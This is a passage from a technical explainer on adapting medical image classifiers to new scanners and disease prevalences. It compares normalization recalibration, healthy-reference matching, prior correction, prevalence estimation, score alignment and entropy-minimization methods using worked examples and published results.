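Training on pseudo-labels can greatly increase errors. With classes imbalanced 100 to 1, adding such training to balanced normalization raised the overall error rate from 29.0% to 36.6% and the average error rate per class from 26.4% to 65.9%. The network had evidently stopped recognizing many of the rarer classes. This fits a cycle in which training on wrong pseudo-labels produces more of them, although Su and colleagues attribute the increase to adapting too closely to each type of corruption in turn. Penalizing departures from the predictions of a network with frozen source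 weights reduced the per-class error to 24.7%.

### A batch with no disease to balance

Balancing gives more weight to diseased images when they are scarce, so it fails if there are none. In an all-healthy batch, every image the network labels as diseased is a false positive, and the "diseased" mean is computed entirely from healthy patients' images.

In the one-channel example, the first pass lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 0.90 and raises false positives from 7% to 18%. The next two passes lower it to 0.56 and 0.35. The threshold eventually reaches zero, where half the healthy patients are false positives, the same as with plain recalibration. The liver network would start with a higher false-positive rate, 48%, and in the model one balanced pass using the source proportions raises it to 62%.

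Screening is almost as difficult. At a prevalence of 0.6% and a specificity of 93%, about 92% of the images that the network labels as diseased are healthy. Even with perfect labels, a batch of 500 contains only three cancers on average, and with equal class weights half of the balanced mean depends on those three women. That alone gives the mean a standard error of 0.29 healthy standard deviations.

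A method could keep the source's mean for diseased images until a diseased image arrives, but that mean comes from the old scanner's images. If the new scanner adds b to every value and all the patients are healthy, the balanced mean moves by only b/2, so half of the scanner effect remains.

### Matching healthy images to healthy images

A batch without disease is useful if the hospital compares it with the right reference. Plain recalibration goes wrong because it treats the mean of healthy patients as though it were the mean of the source's mixture. The developers can instead store the mean m and standard deviation s of healthy source images alone, for every channel. Healthy images at the new hospital then have mean am + b and standard deviation as, which identifies the scanner:

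$$\hat a=\frac{\hat\sigma_H}{s},\qquad \hat b=\hat\mu_H-\hat a\,m.$$

Here H marks the hospital's healthy images. The layer should not use their statistics directly. It needs the statistics that the source's patients would have produced on the new scanner:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\hat a\,\mu_S+\hat b,\qquad \sigma_{\text{new}}=\hat a\,\sigma_S.$$

A diseased or healthy patient then gets the same normalized value as on the source scanner, whatever the prevalence at either site.

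This gives the right answer for both hospitals in the example. At the low-prevalence hospital, healthy images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the layer keeps its source statistics of 1.5 and 1.80. At the other hospital, healthy images have mean −0.819 and standard deviation 0.746, so the layer uses 0.30 and 1.35, the same values that ordinary recalibration gives.

In a deep network, the hospital has to work through the layers in order:

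1. Before release, the developers run healthy source images through the unmodified network and store m and s for every channel. A ResNet-18 has 4,800 normalized channels, so this adds 9,600 numbers.
2. The hospital runs its healthy images through the first convolution and computes their mean and standard deviation in each channel.
3. It estimates the scale and offset of each channel and replaces the first normalization layer's statistics.
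4. It passes the corrected values on to the next normalization layer and repeats the calculation there.
5. After the last layer it freezes all the statistics, so that no patient's result depends on the rest of a batch.

These predictions are derived from the one-channel model, not from an experiment. The biopsy-labelled liver images could be used to test them with little effort. In the training hospital's all-healthy batch, matching healthy images to healthy images should bring specificity back up from 21.9% after recalibration to about 51.6%. A separate set of fatty-liver images would show whether sensitivity also stays the same.

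The method has one property that holds even if the new scanner does more than scale and shift the values. The effective threshold becomes

$$t_{\text{eff}}=\hat\mu_H+\frac{\hat\sigma_H}{s}\,(t-m),$$

which always lies the same number of healthy standard deviations above the healthy mean. Specificity therefore stays the same as long as the shape of the healthy distribution does. Sensitivity has no such protection. If the scanner adds noise that increases the variance by half, specificity stays at 93% in the example but sensitivity falls to 83%. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the noise makes the two groups overlap more.

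### Using a screening cohort

This method makes a screening programme one of the best sources of statistics, when it would otherwise be one of the worst. Nearly all of the women are healthy, so the programme could treat the whole cohort as a healthy reference without labelling anyone. At 0.6% prevalence, the error in the mean is only 0.006D, or 0.018 healthy standard deviations when D = 3.

The few cancers affect the spread more because their values are far from the mean, and they raise the estimated standard deviation by 2.7%. Together, the two errors move the threshold from 1.5 to 1.56, which lowers sensitivity from 93.3% to 92.5%. Plain recalibration on the same cohort would put the threshold near zero and flag almost half of the healthy women.

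In this example, sampling error is larger than the error caused by the cancers in the cohort until the cohort reaches about 600 women. The standard error of the threshold is about 1.46/√n for n women, or 0.18 for 64 women and 0.07 for 500. With 64 women, a typical error puts the false-positive rate between 5% and 9%. Counting images instead of women would overstate the precision, since several views of the same breast aren't independent.

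Removing the cancers that screening detects reduces the error further. Even if every cancer found between rounds in the MASAI trial's AI group had been present at screening, the remaining error in the mean would be about 0.0016D.

### Precedents in other kinds of imaging

Researchers in several fields already normalize images to a reference that disease or treatment should not affect, but they usually normalize pixel values or measured features rather than the activations inside a trained network.

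Brain MRI needs such a reference because its brightness values have no fixed units. White Stripe finds the peak that normal white matter forms in a scan's histogram and takes a narrow band of values around it. It then subtracts the band's mean from the whole scan and divides by the band's standard deviation. The reference is a tissue within each patient, so the method doesn't need healthy volunteers.

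The lesion-height formula can be used to estimate how much this could matter. If lesions fill 2% of a tissue and are five standard deviations brighter than the rest, normalizing by the mean and standard deviation of the whole tissue reduces their height from 5 to 4.0, while normalizing by the healthy part alone leaves it at 5. These figures are calculated rather than measured. White Stripe can still fail if disease is widespread enough to move the white-matter peak.

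RAVEL uses the fluid around and inside the brain as its reference, assuming that disease doesn't change the fluid's brightness. It identifies the main patterns of variation in the fluid across scans, treats them as technical effects, and uses regression to remove them from the rest of the brain. Because it can estimate several patterns, it can correct for more than a single scale and offset.

The closest parallel is in cell microscopy. Biologists grow cells in plates with many small wells, and on each plate they keep some wells as controls, which get either no treatment or only the solvent that carries the drug. They can then express every other well's measurements relative to the controls on the same plate. Even a plate full of strongly acting drugs doesn't distort this correction, because it uses only the control wells. But biologists know which wells are controls, whereas a hospital can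 only presume that a patient is healthy.

ComBat takes a different approach and models disease explicitly. It originated in genetics, and researchers now use it on measurements from brain scans. For patient j at site i, a simplified version of the model is

$$y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta x_{ij}+\gamma_i+\delta_i\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where x is 1 for diseased patients and 0 for healthy ones. β is the effect of disease, γ and δ are the site's offset and scale, and ε is the remaining variation. ComBat removes γ and δ but keeps βx. It also steadies the estimates for small sites by pooling information across many measurements.

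If an analyst leaves out x, the site offset absorbs differences in prevalence, the same error that occurs in recalibration. Including x requires a diagnosis for every patient used in the fit. It also requires some overlap in diagnoses between sites, because no regression can separate β from γ if one site has only diseased patients and the other only healthy ones.

### Practical limits of a healthy reference

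A person without a diagnosis may still have the disease. This hardly matters for breast cancer, but fatty liver is common and often causes no symptoms. In the one-channel model, if 25% of a supposedly healthy reference group had fatty liver, the liver network's threshold would rise from 0.04 to 0.41 and its sensitivity would fall from 92% to 85%. For a disease like this, the hospital would need a separate test to confirm that the reference patients are healthy.

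"Healthy" must also mean the same thing at both sites. The women without cancer in the Duke mammography data had benign masses, but most women in a screening programme have no mass at all. A channel that responds to masses would therefore have a lower average activation in the screening group, even on an identical scanner. Healthy-reference matching would correct for that difference as if the scanner had caused it, which would lower the threshold.

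Age and sex can cause similar errors. Breast tissue tends to become less dense with age, and body size affects ultrasound. If this makes a channel's healthy mean differ by 0.3 standard deviations between the two reference groups, the threshold moves by the same amount. In the example, that changes the false-positive rate from 7% to 12% or 4%, depending on the direction. Hospitals usually record age and sex, so the developers could store separate healthy statistics for each age and sex group and the hospital could weight its patients to match, though this would not correct for unrecorded differences.

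The reference patients need to have been scanned with the same equipment and settings as the patients the model will assess. Images of healthy people may come mainly from a screening unit, while patients with symptoms go to a clinic with a different machine. Normalizing the clinic's images with the screening unit's statistics would then correct for the wrong scanner.

Some channels provide little information about the scanner when every patient is healthy. A channel in a late layer that responds strongly only to tumours may vary little in healthy tissue, so small errors in its standard deviation become large errors in the estimated scale. The correction must also extrapolate from healthy values to the much higher values that tumours produce, where a scanner with nonlinear contrast may behave differently. Keeping the source statistics in these channels, as in selective recalibration, may be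 safer.

A phantom is an artificial object with known properties that technicians scan to check equipment. Scanning the same phantom at both sites avoids the problem of patient differences and can reveal a change in brightness or contrast, which the hospital can correct before the image enters the network. But most phantoms are simple shapes in uniform materials, without the texture of a liver or breast. They may barely activate the channels that respond to tissue, and the scanner's noise reduction can treat a smooth object differently from a patient, so the scale and offset measured on a phantom are unlikely to be right for the deeper layers.

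## Correcting the outputs for the new prevalence

A hospital can also leave the network unchanged and adjust its predictions, which requires little more than an estimate of the share of patients who are ill. It can combine this adjustment with recalibration, but recalibrating first can ruin the estimate.

### Prior correction

Prior correction multiplies the predicted probability of each class k by the ratio of its target prevalence to its source prevalence, then rescales the results to sum to one:

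$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k\,\pi_k^T/\pi_k^S}{\sum_j p_j\,\pi_j^T/\pi_j^S}.$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if each class looks the same at both sites. The re-weighting that Garg and colleagues added to recalibration is the same formula for a source with equally common classes. With two classes, it adds a constant to the logit, the logarithm of the odds of disease:

$$\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{\pi_T}{1-\pi_T}-\log\frac{\pi_S}{1-\pi_S}.$$

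The correction shifts every patient's logit by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. Suppose half the training patients had cancer and the model gives a woman a 90% chance of having it. In a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, her corrected probability is 5.2%.

In the one-channel example with D = 3 and a source prevalence of 50%, the logit is 3(x − 1.5). At 10% prevalence, the correction subtracts 2.2 from the logit. This raises the value of x above which disease is more likely than not from 1.5 to 2.23, which is the error-minimizing threshold at the new prevalence. A hospital that wants to keep sensitivity fixed should keep applying its existing cutoff to the uncorrected score.

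The formula takes the predicted probabilities at face value. If an overconfident network doubled every logit, the same correction would move the threshold only to 1.87. The usual remedy for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number t. Godau and colleagues point out that this can't correct for a change in prevalence, so they add a constant b for each class:

$$f(\varphi)=\varphi/t+b,$$

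where φ is the network's output before it becomes a probability. They fit t and b on labelled development images, giving each class a weight equal to its expected prevalence at the new hospital divided by its prevalence in those images. The hospital provides only the expected prevalences.

They tested this on 30 medical classification tasks, including X-ray, MRI, endoscopy and microscopy. As in their threshold tests, they varied the class balance of held-out images. The predicted probabilities became less accurate as the imbalance grew without the weights, but with them the calibration error stayed close to zero, even when the assumed prevalences were slightly wrong. The expected cost, with every error counted equally, was 25% lower on average than without any correction.

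The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the results are good evidence for prior correction when only prevalence changes. They don't show what happens when the scanner changes too.

Few developers seem to make such a correction. Godau and colleagues found 53 publications that used any of the same data, and only one explicitly mentioned adjusting the predicted probabilities. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) still describes the effect of prevalence shifts on deployed algorithms as often overlooked.

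### Estimating prevalence without labels

The new prevalence can come from medical records or epidemiological studies or, if they don't provide it, may be estimated from the model's own predictions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Since the model is the same, the patient population must have changed, but the true prevalence isn't necessarily 5%.

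Let q be the share of patients flagged. It includes the diseased patients whom the model detects and the healthy ones whom it flags by mistake. If its sensitivity (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are the same as on source data, the prevalence is

$$\hat p=\frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose the pneumonia model detects half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of healthy patients. In August it would flag 0.1% of patients, as expected. If it flagged 5% in January, that would mean 9.9% of patients had pneumonia. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. Their coefficients come from the confusion matrix, which records how often the model assigns each true class to each predicted class.

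The method assumes that each class looks the same at both sites, that every class at the new site occurs in the training data, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. For two classes, the last assumption means that the model must flag diseased and healthy patients at different rates. The model need not be accurate or well calibrated. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true prevalence as the samples grow, but more slowly for a worse classifier. With 500 images and half the patients ill, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points in the one-channel example, but would be 4.7 for the liver ultrasound network.

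The prevalence of a rare disease is much harder to estimate. At a screening prevalence of 0.6%, the one-channel model would need about 90,000 women to bring the standard error down to 0.1 percentage points. Even then, a rise of one point in the false-positive rate would add 1.2 points to the estimate, twice the true prevalence. A screening programme should take the prevalence from its own cancer records instead.

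### Recalibrating first ruins the estimate

In the one-channel example, the source model has a sensitivity of 93% and a false-positive rate of 7%. The table shows the prevalence that a hospital with the same scanner as the source would calculate from those rates, before and after recalibration.

| True prevalence | Flagged, source statistics | Estimate | Flagged, recalibrated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
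| 0% | 7% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 44% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% | 56% | 57% |

With source statistics, the prevalence estimate is correct every time. After recalibration, it stays between 40% and 60% whatever the true prevalence, because the threshold shifts with the patient mix and the model always flags roughly half of the patients. The derivation by Lipton and colleagues requires a fixed model, but recalibration changes the model after the developers have measured its error rates.

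New error rates wouldn't fully solve this. The developers could resample labelled source images to many different prevalences, recalibrate on each set, and look for the prevalence that reproduces the observed 44%. But in this example, 10% and about 37% both reproduce it, so the developers couldn't tell from the match alone which is correct.

A wrong prevalence estimate makes prior correction nearly useless. At the hospital with 10% prevalence, recalibration has lowered the threshold to 0.3. Correcting the outputs for an estimated prevalence of 43% raises it to only 0.37, which reduces false positives from 38% to 36%. Even correcting for the true prevalence would leave the threshold at 0.85 and false positives at 20%, because prior correction assumes that the threshold started at 1.5.

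The liver ultrasound experiments suggest that the same would happen in a real network. In the training hospital's all-healthy batch, the recalibrated network classified 78% of livers as fatty. Correcting that figure using the network's original error rates would give an estimated prevalence of 68% instead of 0%.

Estimating prevalence before recalibration avoids this problem only if the scanner has not changed. Suppose the new scanner subtracts 1.2 from every value and 10% of patients are ill. With source statistics, the model flags 6.5% of patients, which is slightly below the false-positive rate expected from healthy patients alone, so the prevalence estimate falls just below zero. If the scanner adds 1.2 instead, the estimate is 43%.

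The second liver hospital had a different machine, and the share estimated there with source statistics would have been about 88%, when the true share was 69%. In their work on identifying shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence when the cause is really a change in image appearance can severely damage calibration and clinical performance.

A hospital with images of healthy people could avoid both errors by first matching those images to healthy source images, which would remove the scanner effect without moving the threshold. It could then use the source error rates to estimate the prevalence correctly, and apply prior correction last. The one-channel model predicts that this order works, but real networks may not fit the prediction as closely.

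### What a new threshold can repair

In the one-channel model, recalibration doesn't change how patients within a batch are ranked, so a new cutoff can undo the harm completely. If the low-prevalence hospital raises its cutoff until the recalibrated model flags 15% of patients instead of 44%, sensitivity and specificity both return to 93%. The hospital needs to know its prevalence or have some labelled images to choose that cutoff.

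The new cutoff works only for batches with the same composition. If the hospital recalibrates on every batch and then applies this cutoff to a batch where half the patients are ill, it will miss 54% of the ill patients. Freezing the statistics after one recalibration avoids this.

A new cutoff also can't recover diseased patients whose signal a rectifier has erased, as in the earlier example with 90% prevalence, unless another channel still distinguishes them.

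The same limit applies to segmentation. Lowering the threshold can widen an outline that has shrunk and recover a faint lesion that still scores above the tissue around it. But if the lesion's pixels now score the same as healthy tissue, any threshold low enough to include them will also include the healthy tissue.

### Unsupervised Prediction Alignment

Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, the score mapping for mammograms mentioned earlier, resets the threshold without labels. In their mammography study, Roschewitz and colleagues describe three steps:

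1. Collect the model's scores on reference images from the original scanner and on unlabelled images from the new one.
2. Find the mapping that gives the new scores the same cumulative distribution as the reference scores.
3. Apply the mapping to each later score from the new scanner and keep the original threshold.

The mammography model was a ResNet-50, and its reference set held 3,221 screening examinations from Hologic scanners. For each new scanner, the mapping was fitted on 1,000 examinations and tested on 2,500 others, and the draw was repeated 500 times. A second model was tested on Camelyon patches from two unseen hospitals. The table gives Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one).

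| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Mammograms, Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Mammograms, GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Lymph nodes, first new hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Lymph nodes, second new hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

The index improved on only one scanner, but it understates the benefit because it depends only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted substantially on all five test sets, and alignment largely restored it. Alignment also made the probabilities more trustworthy. In the example of a new scanner, it reduced the calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference images.

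The method needed only about 250 examinations (1,000 images) from the new scanner to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a clinic that gradually replaced its scanner, one that added a second scanner, and one whose software update made images sharper. They refitted the mapping for each scanner every week, using the previous two weeks of examinations, and sensitivity and specificity stayed close together.

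A referee noted in the published *Peer Review File* that all the Giotto images came from Hungary and all the others from the United Kingdom, so the largest improvement may reflect a difference in patients as well as equipment. The researchers replied that prevalence was similar in both countries but accepted that other differences between the populations were possible.

These datasets met the method's requirement of similar prevalence, with cancer in 2.5% of the reference images and 1.8% to 1.9% of those from the other scanners. The model's AUC was about 0.89, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of 81% if scores are normally distributed. By a rough calculation from these figures, aligning scores from a population with 1.8% prevalence to the reference would raise the false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, because nearly everyone in both groups is healthy.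 By the same calculation, alignment would lower sensitivity to about 66% in a clinic for women with symptoms where 20% had cancer.

In an experiment added in response to the referees, the researchers took all the Camelyon patches from the original hospitals, so that there was no new stain or scanner to correct, and varied the share with tumours. The more this share differed from the reference, the more alignment changed the predictions. They present this as a way to detect a prevalence shift and advise against using the correction when there is one. The experiment also confirms that the method responds to differences in patients as well as scanners, but they did not report the resulting sensitivity and specificity.

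If the hospital knows its prevalence, it can still use the method by resampling the labelled reference images to match. In the one-channel model, resampling restores sensitivity and specificity to 93% at the low-prevalence hospital, even after recalibration has moved the threshold. If the hospital assumed a prevalence of 15% when the true value was 10%, the false-positive rate would be 11% instead of 7%.

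### Networks prepared for several class mixes

Some methods prepare a network for different prevalences during training. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets*, trained several classifiers on top of shared early layers, each for a population in which a different disease stage was the most common. They simulated these populations by building the logit shift used in prior correction into the training loss.

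At a new hospital, the method learns how much weight to give each classifier and leaves the rest of the network fixed. It makes two altered versions of every scan, for example by rotating it or adding noise, and chooses the weights that make the predictions for the two versions most alike. It never estimates prevalence directly. The assumption is that predictions are most stable when the combined classifier suits the hospital's mix of patients.

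Ma and colleagues tested it on CT scans, grading liver fibrosis in five stages and COVID-19 severity in six. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Patients | No adaptation | Tent | Combined classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver fibrosis, hospital A | 99 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 61.0 |
| Liver fibrosis, hospital B | 50 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 50.7 |
| COVID-19 severity | 370 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 40.2 |

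The improvement is consistent, but the fibrosis test sets are small. At hospital B, it amounts to about five patients.

The researchers attribute the original loss of accuracy to the change in class mix. Resampling the training data to resemble hospital A improved results there, which supports this explanation. Their other argument, that a separate network outlined the liver equally well at every hospital, is weaker because a scanner could blur the subtle signs of fibrosis without making the liver's outline hard to find.

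The label shift adapter of Park and colleagues is a small additional network that takes an estimate of the new site's class mix and adjusts the classifier's last layer and the features that enter it. Park and colleagues train it on labelled source images for the training mix, a balanced mix and the training mix reversed. At the new site, the estimate comes from a running average of the model's predictions, while Tent adapts the earlier layers.

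The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on corrupted photographs with different class mixes. In the training photographs, the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest.

| Test mix | Source | Recalibrated | Tent | Tent with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like training, 50 to 1 | 56.8 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Balanced | 44.7 | 53.2 | 43.7 | 53.9 |
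| Reversed, 50 to 1 | 33.9 | 25.2 | 20.3 | 30.3 |

The first and last rows have equally uneven classes, but recalibration gained 22 points in one and lost 9 in the other. The effect evidently depends less on how uneven the classes are than on how far they differ from the training mix. The adapter recovered much of what Tent lost on the reversed mix but still scored below the unadapted network.

Also replacing batch normalization with the layer from NOTE gave much better results. On the reversed mix, that layer reached 49.7% without the adapter and 71.6% with it. Adjusting only the output logits for the estimated mix, with the same layer and entropy minimization, gave 39.7%. This is consistent with the view that output correction works poorly when earlier layers have distorted the features or the estimate. However, these experiments used photographs in ten classes and did not include a comparable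 test of the adapter on a rare disease.

### Entropy minimization

After recomputing the statistics, Tent trains the network to be more confident by minimizing the entropy of its predictions,

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. No labels are involved, so a wrong prediction becomes more confident just as a right one does.

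This can go wrong in a simple case with two classes, where training can change only one offset, added to every patient's logit z. Each patient's contribution to the offset's update is proportional to z p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of disease, so positive logits raise the offset and negative logits lower it. Predictions that are about 82% certain have the largest effect. If most patients appear healthy, the offset usually falls, so the model classifies more patients as healthy and the next step lowers the offset further.

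This fits the earlier example of Nielen and colleagues' Camelyon network, which at first classified 85% of another hospital's patches as normal and then classified all of them as normal, although half contained tumour.

Adaptation improved the same network at a different hospital, where its initial error was smaller. The network classified 62.8% of patches as normal before adaptation and 52.4% after, close to the true 49.8%. Nielen and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how biased the initial predictions are. In their account, the change of hospital moves many tumour patches across a fixed decision boundary and into the normal group, and entropy minimization then tightens that mixed group.

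These networks used group normalization, so their collapse is evidence about entropy minimization alone. Recalibrating first could change how entropy minimization fails. In the one-channel model at 10% prevalence, a recalibrated network flags 44% of patients, which looks well balanced, but 78% of those flagged are healthy. Further training could increase the network's confidence in these errors without any obvious collapse.

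### Giving predicted classes equal weight

To prevent collapse, Nielen and colleagues divide each image's entropy by the number of classes, K, times the share of images with the same predicted class:

$$L=\frac1B\sum_i\frac{H(p_i)}{K\,\hat P(\hat y_i)}.$$

B is the batch size and P̂ is a running average of the predicted class shares. If the network classifies 85% of patches as normal and 15% as tumour, each normal patch gets a weight of 0.59 and each tumour patch 3.33. Each predicted class then has half the total weight, so the majority class no longer dominates training.

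On Camelyon, balanced accuracy averaged over all pairs of hospitals was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the new loss. Tent fell to about chance level (50%) on a substantial fraction of the pairs, while the new loss never did. Accuracy was measured on images kept out of the adaptation, which matters because a running score can look acceptable even if the model collapses near the end.

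Gains were smaller elsewhere. Balanced accuracy rose from 86.6% to 89.9% on tumour patches from four organs, from 59.4% to 62.7% on mammograms, and from 42.9% to 44.0% on brain tumour MRI. The AUC rose by only 0.2 points on average. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving the threshold, which Unsupervised Prediction Alignment can do without further training when prevalence is similar. Another reason for the small AUC gain, according to Nielen and colleagues, is that entropy minimization also makes wrong predictions confident, which harms the ranking.

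The equal weights suit Camelyon because about half the patches contain tumour. At a screening prevalence of 0.6%, the one-channel model with source statistics flags 7.2% of women. The loss gives each flagged woman about 13 times the weight of an unflagged woman, so half of the training signal comes from the flagged group. About 92% of the women in that group are healthy, and the training makes the model more confident that they are ill.

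The loss can move the threshold the wrong way, even though it doesn't require the model to call half the patients ill. If training can change only the shared offset, its first step in the one-channel model raises every patient's score at 10% prevalence, and by more at 0.6%. This happens because the flagged patients include many uncertain cases, which have a large effect on the offset, and the new weights increase that effect. The first step of ordinary entropy minimization lowers the scores.

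Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the predicted class shares may get worse when the class mix is imbalanced or batches are very small. But even a perfect estimate of those shares would give the false positives too much weight. They tested changing class mixes on ImageNet-C photographs, with one class dominating each batch, and found that averaging over a longer period raised accuracy from 38.2% to 46.8%. A longer average helps if the mix evens out over time, but the mix in a screening programme doesn't, because most women are healthy in every period.
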